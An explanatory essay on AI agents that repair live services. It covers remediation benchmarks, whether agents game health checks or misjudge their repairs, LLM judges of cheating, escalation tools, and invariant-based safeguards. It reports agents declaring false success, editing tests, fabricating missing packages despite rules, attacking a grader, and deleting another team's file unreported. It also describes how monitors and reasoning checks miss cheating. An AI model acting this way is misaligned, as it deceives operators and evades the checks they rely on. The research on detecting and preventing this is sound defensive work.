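DNS faults account for much of the gap. They make up 96 of the 302 incidents, and all five models scored zero on them. GLM, the best of the five, proposed 120 invalid plans, 96 of them for DNS faults. Its plans for other faults were valid about 88 percent of the time. Qi, Luan and colleagues note that Qwen's DNS plans often omitted the required dependency. An agent working on a live cluster could look it up, so the failure rate on R2Act may be higher than such an agent's would be. But the models also gained little from reading the evidence. Given the correct diagnosis, a fixed table that assigns one action to each type of fault produced valid repairs in 59.9 percent of incidents, almost the same as GLM.

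The researchers also tested whether valid plans work. They injected all 302 faults again, carried out Qwen's proposed repairs on a live cluster, and checked the system's health within 75 seconds. All 146 of its valid plans restored the service, which is good evidence that the list contains working repairs. It is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the researchers counted a plan as a success only if it was already on the list. The test therefore did not show how many of the other 156 plans would also have ended the failure. R2Act may reject some correct repairs, just as overspecified tests can reject correct patches.

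It may also accept some that would fail in production. The list treats a restart as the valid response to network delay, and all 13 of Qwen's plans for that fault passed the replay. In a real data centre, restarting a service usually wouldn't fix a slow network. R2Act creates its delays with Chaos Mesh, one of the tools that inject symptoms. The restarts may therefore have worked because the injected delay disappeared with the old pod, as the faults did in ITBench.

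## Whether agents game the signal or mistake it for health

An agent that restarts the leaking checkout service and closes the incident may believe that it has repaired the service, or it may have found the leak and closed the incident anyway because the alert had stopped. The first is honest misjudgement and the second is gaming. An agent that misjudges needs better evidence, such as a count of free connections, but one that games the check may already have that evidence. Its operators need a check that is harder to satisfy, or a way to make reporting the leak the easier choice.

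### What would tell them apart

Asking an agent whether it knowingly gamed the signal works poorly as a test. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models look for hidden text in simulated computer systems without breaking set rules. Every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half of the time. They often called it allowed, which AISI accepts may be a genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning was also little help, because it often didn't mention the cheating. In some runs, though, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

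The record of a run is more useful. Misjudgement is the simpler explanation if the agent's last test before it declared success had passed, but not if that test had failed. It also matters whether the agent satisfied the check, because an agent that stops while the error rate is still high has gained nothing by gaming.

Experimenters can also change the agent's options, for example by adding a tool for reporting problems. An agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed, so if the tool reduces cheating, at least some agents had noticed. The effect of a new rule is harder to interpret, because the rule may restrain an agent that already knew the repair was wrong or may be how the agent learns that it is.

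### Two gates after every repair

*Incident-Arena* has the most detailed record of how recent agents' repairs fail. Its 20 tasks run on three applications: a workplace chat system modelled on Slack (13 tasks), a business-management system (6) and an online shop (1). The researchers ran ten models three times per task at every available level of reasoning effort, for 3,000 trials in all. An agent has an hour and can read logs and metrics, but it can change only what the task permits.

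Once the agent has finished, a hidden program grades the repair, which must pass two gates. The outcome gate sends fresh traffic and measures how many requests succeed, how many fail and how long they take. The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the repair is still in place, that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and that protected data are intact. An agent therefore can't pass by emptying a queue or switching off traffic. On all 20 tasks, the researchers' own fix passed and an agent that did nothing failed.

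GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59 percent of its trials across all effort levels. The main text reports 1,948 failures, but the appendix's results for each task imply 1,861, so the overall pass rate is either 35 or 38 percent. The failure classes below use the main text's total. They overlap because one run can fail in several ways. The last column assigns each failure only to the first class whose rule it met. Two figures in that column are estimates based on the shares reported for each model.

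| What went wrong | Failures that fit | Failures sorted here first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never declared the repair complete | 317 | 317 |
| It changed something the task didn't permit | 448 | about 428 |
| The planted fault or its damage remained | 809 | 170 |
| The repair didn't last | 782 | about 517 |
| The agent declared success too early | 756 | 466 |

The 756 early declarations look more like misjudgement than gaming. In each, the agent declared the service repaired while it was still outside its normal limits. An agent gaming the signal would have waited for a good reading. But the agent couldn't see the exact limits the graders used, so it may have treated a partial improvement as enough.

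The 782 repairs that didn't last fit either explanation. Each worked when the agent declared success, then failed after a restart or the next trigger. An agent could produce this result by forgetting to save a setting permanently or by making a temporary change it knew would satisfy the monitor.

Partial repairs also suggest misjudgement. Twelve tasks had more than one fault, and in 595 runs of these tasks, agents made only some of the necessary changes. Of those 595 runs, 15 passed, but the agents had declared 549 complete.

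### The right actions and a failed repair

Agents often came much closer to success than the pass rate shows. In 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with a usable record, the agent took every action in the reference solution, but only 59 percent of those 1,638 runs passed. Of the runs where the agent missed at least one action, 5.5 percent passed.

That leaves 672 runs in which the agent had made the whole repair and still failed. In some, a queue was still draining or a restart was still in progress when the agent declared success. In others, the agent never cleared the duplicate records or backlog that the fault had left. Some agents undid their own work. In 38 runs, for example, the agent fixed a connection pool and then raised it above its permitted maximum.

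It is unclear how many of these runs failed on outcome and how many on safety. According to the main text, 340 of the 672 failed only the outcome gate, but a table in the appendix shows only 246 such failures in all 3,000 trials. The two figures can't both be right, and the paper doesn't reconcile them.

Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for those that took ten minutes or more. Few of the slower agents can have spent that time only watching the system. Most agents with a complete repair went on to change something else, and these passed 53 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those that left the system alone. This comparison may exaggerate the harm of further changes, since an agent that sees a bad reading has good reason to keep working. But the quicker agents also did better on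 11 of the 12 individual tasks with enough runs to compare.

Extra reasoning didn't help much either. Among the eight models with five effort levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2 percent at the lowest level to 43.8 percent at the highest, a gain that could be chance, while the average cost of a run grew 2.3 times. One model, Muse Spark 1.3, did improve substantially, from 23 to 42 percent. The small overall gain would make sense if the agents lacked evidence, because an agent has to wait for a later reading to learn whether a queue will empty, however long it thinks about the current one. But more reasoning might not help an agent that was gaming the check either.

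### A fault that came back every second

One experiment in *Incident-Arena* comes close to separating the two explanations. In a modified task, an outside process that the agent couldn't reach re-applied a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent had to report whether it had resolved the fault.

One agent attempted the modified task 17 times and the ordinary task 17 times. On the ordinary task, it repaired the fault and reported this correctly every time. On the modified task, it reported the fault resolved in 11 runs and unresolved in 6. The outcome checks rejected all 11 false reports.

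In each of those 11 runs, the agent had first tried writing to the database, and the write succeeded because the fault had not yet returned. The agent therefore had real evidence of a repair but trusted it too much. This is good evidence that the agent misjudged the repair in these runs, though it comes from one agent on one altered task. The researchers present the experiment as a test of their checks, not of agents' honesty.

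An agent can select for false successes without trying to game the signal. Suppose a test write succeeds by luck one time in ten, and the agent alternates between attempted repairs and test writes until a write succeeds. Even if it repairs nothing, it has a 65 percent chance of seeing a success within ten test writes. The agent may sincerely believe the result, but stopping at the first success selects for lucky writes, just as a blind patch search selects for wrong patches that pass.

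### Four judges of the same runs

*Incident-Arena* checked for gaming by having another model judge the record of each run and give it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more marked the run as suspicious, which could mean only that the agent had searched for solution files. A score of 0.85 or more marked it as an exploit, meaning the agent had tried to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair. The scoring was then repeated with other judges, and all four scored the same 2,272 trials.

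| Judge | Suspicious or worse | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The number of exploits is zero, about 23 or about 73, depending on the judge. The researchers don't claim that any one judge is more accurate than the others.

Some agreement between judges is bound to happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of trials on which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected from chance alone, then

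κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra chose the same category for 44.4 percent of trials. Opus 5 labeled 85.0 percent of trials honest and Astra labeled 31.7 percent honest, so both would choose "honest" by chance in about 27 percent. Adding the trials that both would label suspicious by chance brings the expected agreement, *p*ₑ, to 36.7 percent. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore (0.444 − 0.367) / (1 − 0.367), or 0.12. Other pairs had higher kappas, up to 0.67.

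Much of the disagreement is about how bad a trial has to be before it counts. Opus 5.5 and Astra had a kappa of only 0.20, but their scores ranked the trials in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.85.

A stated rate of gaming therefore means little without its judge and threshold. If a company's old agent scores 15 percent under Opus 5 and its new one scores 40 percent under Astra, the new agent may well game the signal less. Comparisons under a single judge are safer, provided the judge isn't biased towards particular models. The rates are also uncertain because the judges between them refused nearly a quarter of the 3,000 runs. If they refused the ones that looked most like attacks, the remaining runs would understate the problem. The US standards agency NIST similarly describes its own counts of cheating as detections by its current tool, not as an absolute claim about any model.

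Judges can do better when cheating leaves a clear trace. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, tested coding agents that could write the expected answers into their programs or edit the test files. They found that an LLM judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that hidden tests added little. Repairs to a running service are seldom so clear, because a restart is both a common shortcut and a standard first response. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers human inspection and LLM judges potentially unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A remediation benchmark could do the same, for instance by including an editable alert limit that no legitimate repair would change.

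The rate of reward hacking also depends on how it is defined. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts skipping a verification step among the shortcuts. By that standard, some of *Incident-Arena*'s early declarations could count as reward hacking, even if the agent thought it was done.

Misjudgement can't explain every case. While the benchmark was being built, one agent working on an earlier version of the tasks attacked its grading system instead of completing its task.

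### A way to report the problem

Agents in *Incident-Arena* could succeed honestly, but faulty tests can prevent this. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) ran eight models as coding agents on each of nine programming problems whose checker rejected valid solutions or contained bad data. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hardcoded an answer or modified the test files.

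She varied an escalation channel, which let the agent report a problem to an independent authority, and a written policy that prohibited editing tests and hardcoding. Each condition had 360 runs.

| What the agent received | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to hack | 16.9% |
| The escalation tool | 15.0% |
| The policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

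With both, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely, while the other two, both Gemini models, still hacked. The agents solved about as many problems as before, so they weren't using the tool to give up.

Many of the agents had noticed the defect. Gomez also checked their visible reasoning and code comments, and found some concern about the tests in 797 of 1,800 runs. The agents mentioned a concern in their final answer in only 213 runs, although nothing prevented them from doing so. When they used the tool, they named the actual defect in 153 of 154 reports, and only 2 of those 154 runs also involved hacking. This is much stronger evidence that agents knew about the problem than anything in *Incident-Arena*, where they may have missed what was wrong.

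Not every hack was necessarily deliberate. Some agents may have thought editing a broken test was a legitimate repair, and in 70 of the runs counted as hacking, the agent edited a test file but also submitted a correct solution. The tool's effect is also hard to isolate, because its instructions told agents that escalating was always better than gaming the tests. Nine competition problems are a narrow basis for predictions about live services, but the design would carry over easily. A remediation agent could have a third option besides "resolved" and "still trying", namely "the alert is quiet, but the fault remains".

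### Inventing the missing part

Agents most need a way to report that they can't fix a problem when no real repair is possible. Suppose the checkout service's payment provider is unreachable and the agent has been told to make checkouts succeed. The agent could write a stand-in that approves every payment. This would clear the alert, but the shop would ship goods without being paid for them.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested a close equivalent. Matter gave agents software to install whose tests needed a package the agents couldn't legitimately obtain, for instance because it was on a private server. The tests could pass only if the agent invented a replacement or changed the tests. He then tried several safeguards on two models, with 16 runs for each.

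| Safeguard | Qwen3.5-Plus runs that cheated | GPT-5.6 Luna runs that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Escalation tool | 16 | 16 |
| Gomez's policy | 16 | 16 |
| Gomez's policy and tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy with a ban on replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
| That policy and the tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct ban in the prompt, with an order to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| The same, plus a tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

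The tool didn't help by itself, and neither model ever used it. A rule that named the exact behaviour worked when combined with a clear way to stop. On a control task where installation was possible, the agents succeeded every time and never escalated, so the safeguards didn't make them give up too soon.

Some of the logs don't fit either explanation neatly. In an earlier set of runs, the prompt contained a rule against writing replacements. One agent recalled the rule, looked for the real package, and then wrote a fake one, calling it "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Another quoted the rule, acknowledged that it should report failure, and then decided that it was only providing what the project required. Both agents knew the rule and knew that the package was missing, so they didn't misread the signal. But if their words reflect what drove them, they didn't think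 they were cheating either. Matter cautions that the logs show what agents wrote before acting, not necessarily why they acted.

The surrounding instructions also affected how often agents cheated. An existing installation agent called Repo2Run still cheated in 13 of 16 runs with the strongest set of safeguards. Repo2Run reminds the model after every step to get the tests to pass. When Matter removed the reminder and replaced the main prompt, the agent cheated in none of the 16 runs. He changed both at once, so either could be responsible. In a separate comparison, asking agents to report whether the tests passed, rather than to make them pass, had no effect.

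Misjudgement is also common in this kind of work. Matter cites DeployBench, in which agents have to set up published research software so that an experiment can run. Of 181 recorded failures, 102 occurred because the agent stopped too early, after checks that didn't cover the whole task.

### How much models differ

The choice of model can matter as much as the safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates at the high end of the range, with 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 4.1 percent, with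 a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. This uncertainty makes the order of the leading models unclear, but it can't explain the gap of about 60 percentage points between the lowest and highest rates.

In one scenario that resembles operations work, an agent asked to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. The agent reached its target but harmed something the target didn't measure. Its intent is again in question, since it may not have known that the file was in use. An agent that rarely cheats can still make honest mistakes. In *Incident-Arena*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra still failed about 41 percent of its trials, and roughly a quarter of those failures were early declarations.

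Reports from everyday use also suggest that outright gaming accounts for the smaller share of problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An LLM labelled 43.4 percent of them as overeagerness, 6.0 percent as reward hacking and 2.4 percent as faking a metric. Nobody has verified these reports, and a false repair that satisfies the monitor is the kind of incident a user wouldn't notice and report.

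AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods substantially affect this behaviour.

### What training on health signals could add

A company that runs many services has thousands of past incidents and an automatic signal of whether each alert cleared. It could use that signal as the reward to train a remediation agent by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. NIST warns that such training can converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. None of the experiments above trained an agent on health signals, so what follows is inference.

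Suppose an agent initially restarts the checkout service in half of incidents and looks for the bug in the other half. Restarting clears the alert within the time limit in 95 percent of cases. Trying to fix the bug does so in 60 percent, because it takes longer and sometimes fails. In a simplified model of training, each round multiplies each action's share by its success rate. The ratio of restarts to attempted fixes therefore grows by a factor of 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58, per round and reaches about 99 to 1 after ten rounds.

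The trained agent might restart the service without intending to deceive anyone. The gaming happened during training, which selected actions for their effect on the alert and left the agent with a habit that looks like ordinary misjudgement. The agent's reasoning could be sincere, so a monitor that checks it for signs of cheating would find none. If the reward depended on the state of the service an hour later, most restarts would go unrewarded, because the leak empties the pool in 50 minutes.

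Some evidence suggests that training can reinforce worse habits. Gomez describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents were given test tasks that were impossible as configured, looked for workarounds, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that a training run that contributed to the model had rewarded probing outside the permitted environment, and that such probing had increased during the run. Faisal reports Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A remediation agent that was rewarded for restarts during training might therefore be more likely to edit an alert, though none of these studies tested this.

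Training can also help if the reward is good. Lu and colleagues improved a model's repairs by using a strict standard for tests to select its training examples. Agents trained with rewards based on gates like *Incident-Arena*'s might learn to wait for a queue to drain and then leave the system alone. Operators would then need other checks not used in training, just as a patch revised using some tests needs to be checked with others.

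Agents can pick up shortcuts from the records they read, without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. When the shared record was empty and agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated. When agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. When they saw that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Many remediation agents will consult a history of past incidents. If that history lists the checkout service's restarts as "resolved", it may influence agents in much the same way as a record of accepted cheats.

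## Invariants that every repair must preserve

Better rewards and cleaner incident records only make false repairs less likely. Operators can also define invariants in advance. These are conditions, such as "no accepted order is lost", that no repair may break, whatever the agent believes or intends.

Let *x* be the state of the system and *a*(*x*) its state after an action *a*. The action preserves an invariant *I* if, for every state *x*,

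*I*(*x*) ⇒ *I*(*a*(*x*))

In words, if *I* holds before the action, it also holds afterward. If *I* holds at the start and every permitted action preserves it, it holds after any sequence of permitted actions. This is useful against an agent that keeps trying until an alert clears, because the agent can't break the invariant however long it searches, even though each attempt gives it another chance to pass a weak test.

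The definition doesn't restrict actions when *I* is already false, and incidents often start that way. If a fault has damaged three orders, "every order is intact" is false, so an action that damages a fourth still satisfies the definition. The shop needs a version relative to the state before the action, such as "every order that was intact before the action is intact after it".

### Closure and convergence

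An agent that does nothing preserves every invariant, so a repair must also meet a second standard, which the theory of self-stabilisation calls convergence. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, studied machines that can observe only their neighbours but must together keep the whole system in a "legitimate" state. He required that every possible move from a legitimate state lead to another legitimate state, which computer scientists now call closure. He also required convergence, meaning that the system reaches a legitimate state in a finite number of moves from any starting state, however corrupted.

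His first solution arranges the machines in a ring and gives each one a number. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may move, so that the machines take turns. With three machines and the numbers 0, 1 and 2, there are two rules:

- If the first machine's number equals the last machine's, the first machine may add 1 to its own (2 becomes 0).
- If any other machine's number differs from its left neighbour's, it may copy the neighbour's.

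From 0, 0, 0 only the first machine may move, which gives 1, 0, 0. Then only the second may move, and so on around the ring. Suppose an error changes the numbers to 0, 1, 2, so the second and third machines may both move. If the second moves first, the result is 0, 0, 2. If the third moves first, the result is 0, 1, 1. In both cases exactly one machine may move next, so the ring has recovered.

An invariant check covers only closure. It can reject an action that would take the system out of its legitimate states, but it can't ensure that a failed system returns to them. Restarting the leaking checkout service may not break any invariant the shop wants, but the leak remains. Confirming convergence requires a separate check, after the action, that the failure has ended and doesn't return.

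Dijkstra's ring also recovers without a record of whose turn it was. After the error, the next turn goes to the third machine in one case and the second in the other, and both count as recovery under his definition. This hardly matters for turn-taking, but it can matter a great deal for customer data.

### Consistent data and the right data

*Automatic Detection and Repair of Errors in Data Structures* (Demsky and Rinard, 2003) describes a tool that brings damaged data back to a consistent state. It works in four steps:

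1. A developer writes a specification, which translates the raw data into sets and relations and lists the constraints they must satisfy.
2. The tool builds this model from the current data and looks for violated constraints.
3. For each violation, it lists the alternative ways to satisfy the constraint and favours the one that changes the data least.
4. It makes the change and repeats the process until every constraint holds.

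Fixing a violation of one constraint can violate another, so the tool checks beforehand whether repairs could cycle and rejects the specification if it can't rule this out. It therefore converges on data that satisfy the constraints, unless it runs out of resources.

Demsky and Rinard illustrate this with a four-block disk that holds two files: "abst", which starts at block 0, and "intro", which starts at block 2. A file table records which block follows each block, using −1 for the end of a file and −2 for a free block.

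| Block | Next block, before repair | Next block, after repair | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None needed |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | There is no block 5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | Two files shared block 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | No file uses this block |

The tool ended the sharing by cutting intro's link to block 1. If the block held intro's text, intro has now lost it and abst ends with part of intro. Cutting abst's link instead would have produced an equally consistent table, because the constraints don't record which file owned the block.

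The same thing happened with real documents. Demsky and Rinard damaged Microsoft Word files in four ways, and Word would not open three of the four kinds. It opened every repaired file, but some had lost content. The repair can therefore replace an error message, which tells the user that the file is damaged, with a missing passage that the user may not notice.

In *Goal-Directed Reasoning for Specification-Based Data Structure Repair* (2006), Demsky and Rinard write that the goal of repair is data that lets the program continue acceptably, though it may differ from what a correct program would have produced. They distinguish five outcomes, which the examples below illustrate with a shop's order for three books at $20 each.

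| Outcome | Data after the repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | What a correct program would have stored | The total is unreadable, and the repair recalculates $60 |
| Restoration | Correct, but for a different input | Quantity and total are both lost, and the repair enters one book for $20 |
| Patching | Usable, but no correct program would store them | No constraint links total to quantity, and the repair enters three books for $20 |
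| Updating | Able to crash the program, because a constraint is missing | No constraint covers the currency, which stays blank |
| Overcorrection | Changed from right to wrong by a mistaken constraint | Totals must exceed zero, so the repair charges for a free order |

Only correction restores the right data after damage, and it generally requires enough redundant information to rebuild what the fault destroyed. None of the five covers an order that is well formed but lists two books when the customer asked for three. Demsky and Rinard place such errors outside their system's scope, though they suggest recording the program's input so that a repair could use it. They also accept that stopping is sometimes better than repairing. A shop can hold a doubtful order and ask the customer, although stopping may be disastrous for a computer that controls something physically unstable.

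### Learning invariants from normal runs

Somebody has to write such a specification. *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, which instead learns invariants from a program's normal runs. It keeps simple relations that held every time, such as "this index is never negative". Monitors stop the program if it writes outside a block of memory or jumps to code that it shouldn't run. ClearView then looks for learned invariants that the program broke just before failing, and generates patches that enforce them, for instance by setting a negative index to 0.

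ClearView provisionally counts a patch as a success once the program has run for ten seconds without failing or crashing. Ten seconds is too short to catch a leak that takes 50 minutes to cause harm, but the test is more defensible here because ClearView keeps scoring the patch afterwards and the patch changes what the program does only when the invariant is violated.

The US defence research agency DARPA hired a security company as a red team to attack ClearView. The red team had ClearView's source code and used ten exploits against an old version of the Firefox browser. ClearView blocked all ten, and for seven it found patches that let Firefox carry on working. It could patch two more after the researchers changed a setting for one and broadened the training for the other. The last needed an invariant about a sum of several lengths, which the learning tool couldn't express. Finding a patch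 took 4.9 minutes on average, compared with a cited average of 28 days for human maintainers. The red team found no difference in how the patched browser displayed 57 ordinary web pages, but pages took three times as long to load with every monitor switched on.

In a later audit, Qi and colleagues counted 9 of the 10 vulnerabilities as patched by ClearView and at least 4 of those patches as correct. GenProg did far worse, although the two systems faced different kinds of bug. Learned invariants gave ClearView evidence that a set of tests doesn't contain, but up to five of its nine patches may still have kept Firefox running without doing quite the right thing. That is a good trade-off for a browser under attack but a poor one for a shop's accounts, and Perkins and colleagues consider the approach less suitable for programs with precise correctness requirements.

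A learned invariant also describes what a program has done, which may differ from what it should do. If the shop trained such a system in a quiet week, it might learn that no order exceeds 20 items and then interfere with a school's order for 30. It would also learn no invariant that rules out the connection leak, because the checkout service leaks connections in every normal run.

### Five invariants for the checkout service

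The shop can write its own invariants for an LLM agent that repairs the checkout service. Each invariant below blocks a repair that would clear the alert without fixing the problem.

| Invariant | False repair it blocks |
|---|---|
| Alert rules, health probes and logging stay as they were | Raising the alert's limit, or replacing a deep probe with a shallow one |
| Every customer who was allowed to reach the checkout still is | Disabling the checkout, or cutting off the users whose requests fail |
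| Every accepted order survives unchanged | Emptying a stuck queue, or restarting a program that holds unsaved orders |
| No order ships until the real payment provider confirms payment | Replacing an unreachable provider with a stand-in that approves everything |
| The programs' connection limits never add up to more than the database can supply | Enlarging the checkout's pool at the other programs' expense |

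The second invariant concerns who is allowed in and not how much traffic arrives, because traffic rises and falls by itself.

An agent that picked at random among the five actions that clear the checkout's alert would have a one-in-five chance of fixing the bug. The invariants rule out disabling the checkout and raising the alert's limit. They also rule out enlarging the pool if that would exceed the database's supply, which leaves two actions and raises the chance to one in two. The invariants can't distinguish the fix from a restart, and they shouldn't forbid the restart, because it lets customers pay again.

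Invariants also have to be measured, which poses the same difficulties as measuring any health signal. A program can compare alert rules before and after an action, but the shop needs a second record, such as the payment provider's list of charges, to confirm that no order has disappeared.

### Enforcement outside the model

A separate program that the agent can't modify should check each action before it takes effect, because an agent may violate invariants that are only written in its prompt. In Matter's experiments, one agent quoted the rule against fake packages and then wrote one anyway. Kubernetes supports such checks through admission control, which lets a program inspect a requested change to the cluster and reject it.

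Ordinary permissions are mostly enough to protect monitoring settings. The agent's account can read alert rules but not write them, so nobody has to judge which edits are harmless. Probes are harder to protect because Kubernetes stores them in the same configuration as settings the agent may legitimately need to change, such as memory limits. An admission check can compare the old and new versions of the configuration and reject any update that alters a probe.

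Neither measure blocks every way to silence an alert without fixing the problem. An agent that can edit the checkout service's code could make the service report failed payments as successes, and the alert would stop firing even though the agent never changed it. At least one measurement therefore has to come from a source the agent can't modify, such as the payment provider's own count.

Rule languages extend this kind of control to agents that don't work through Kubernetes. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. A rule for the shop could trigger before any shell command, check whether the command edits a probe, and stop the agent if it does. The other possible responses are to ask a person, run a prepared action, or make the model reconsider.

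Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested hand-written rules on an agent that received risky programming tasks. The rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 percent, excluding two categories in which the agent's code never contained the intended flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one interruption in six was unnecessary. With the rules in place, a simulated robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, and its completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The checks added only milliseconds.

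These are good results for known dangers, but the researchers wrote the rules from the test set's own descriptions of the risks, so the scores are weak evidence about dangers nobody has described. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, an older model, caught 87 percent of risky programs and prevented traffic violations in 5 of 8 driving scenarios.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) assumes that some harmful actions will get through. Its rules are in plain English, and the agent checks them after each relevant step. Under one rule, the agent checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected directory. If so, it deletes the copy, abandons the task, and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

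With GPT-5 as the model, AIR detected 94 to 100 percent of incidents across three types of agent. It raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but made them take 1.40 to 1.44 times as long. Checking after an action also comes too late to protect some invariants. Of the 567 incidents that the programming agent caused, 445 were in categories that Xiao and colleagues treated as irreversible, such as posting sensitive files online. The shop should therefore enforce "every accepted order survives" before an action runs.

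AIR also depends on the agent's own judgment, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that can conclude that a fake package is normal setup may also conclude that no incident has occurred. AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary program code, so the agent's judgment doesn't affect whether a rule applies, but the code detects only what its programmer thought to look for. Code is the better choice for the shop's alert rules and probes, because a program can compare them exactly.

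### Missing invariants and necessary exceptions

No list of invariants is complete. The five above would allow a repair that stops the shop's confirmation emails, because none of them covers email. Such gaps matter more when an agent retries, because the invariants leave it only the false repairs that nobody thought to forbid.

One way to catch unforeseen damage is to require the agent to declare what a repair will change and leave everything else the same. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to agents that modify their own prompts, tools and settings. A separate tracker compares the system before and after a change and rejects any effect that the agent didn't declare. In testing, it caught the missing effect in all 300 deliberately incomplete declarations and raised no false alarms on 300 complete ones. The tracker covers only the kinds of state that its designers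 included. It would also suit the shop's settings better than its orders, which change constantly even when the agent does nothing.

Sometimes the right repair has to break an invariant. When banks decline a batch of stolen cards and an alert counts the declines as failed checkouts, the service is working and the repair is to change the alert. When a deep liveness probe keeps restarting healthy servers, the repair is to make the probe shallower. Ending a retry overload may require turning customers away. Like a mistaken constraint in data structure repair, an absolute ban on such changes would force the agent either to leave the fault alone or to damage something that works.

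If an alert is faulty, the shop can let the agent propose a change and have a person approve it. The old alert should keep running beside the new one for a while, and the agent shouldn't be able to cite the new alert as evidence that its own repair worked. Turning customers away is a more urgent decision, because waiting for approval prolongs the outage. The shop could authorise it in advance, provided the block expires automatically and the monitor counts every blocked customer as a failed checkout, so that the alert stays on until those customers can pay. The rule against losing accepted orders needs no such exception, because an agent that can't proceed without deleting them can stop and call someone.

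## Bounded actions, rate limits and undo

Invariants block only the damage somebody thought to forbid. To limit other damage, operators restrict how much a repair can change and how quickly, and they keep a way to undo it. Automation needs these limits more than human operators do, because a program can repeat one mistake on thousands of machines before anyone reads the first alert.

### How automation spreads a mistake

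The *Emergency Response* chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes a program that retired small server installations by wiping their disks. During a routine test, engineers submitted two requests to retire the same installation. The first attempt failed. On the second, the program looked up which machines were in the rack, got an empty list and passed it to the machine database as a filter. An empty filter matched every machine, so the program began wiping all such installations worldwide.

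The on-call engineers received an alert for the first site and redirected its traffic, which was the normal procedure. When alerts arrived from everywhere else, they switched off all of their team's automation. Within an hour they had moved the traffic to larger installations with enough capacity, so users noticed slower responses at most. Rebuilding most of the lost capacity took three days. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, give a slightly different version, in which an engineer tried to retire one rack by hand. In both accounts, the cause was a query that matched far more machines than anyone intended.

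The AWS outage of October 2025 began in automation that kept network addresses up to date. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program wrote plans listing which load balancers should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and three copies of a second program applied them. Before starting, each copy checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy passed this check and then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, another copy applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. When the other copy deleted that old plan, DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer pointed to any load balancer, and the automation could not apply any further plan. Engineers had to restore the address by hand, more than two and a half hours after it disappeared.

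Health checks caused a separate problem later that morning. AWS was putting new servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so some healthy servers failed their checks. As the checks alternated between failing and passing, the load-balancing system kept removing servers and putting them back. This extra work delayed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service, leaving some applications without enough. Almost three hours after their monitoring had detected the problem, engineers ended it by switching off the failover.

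AWS promised a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. Failing open helps only when every server fails its check, so this limit would help when only some do. If a load balancer may remove at most two of ten servers, eight stay in service even when nine fail their checks, though some of those eight may really be broken.

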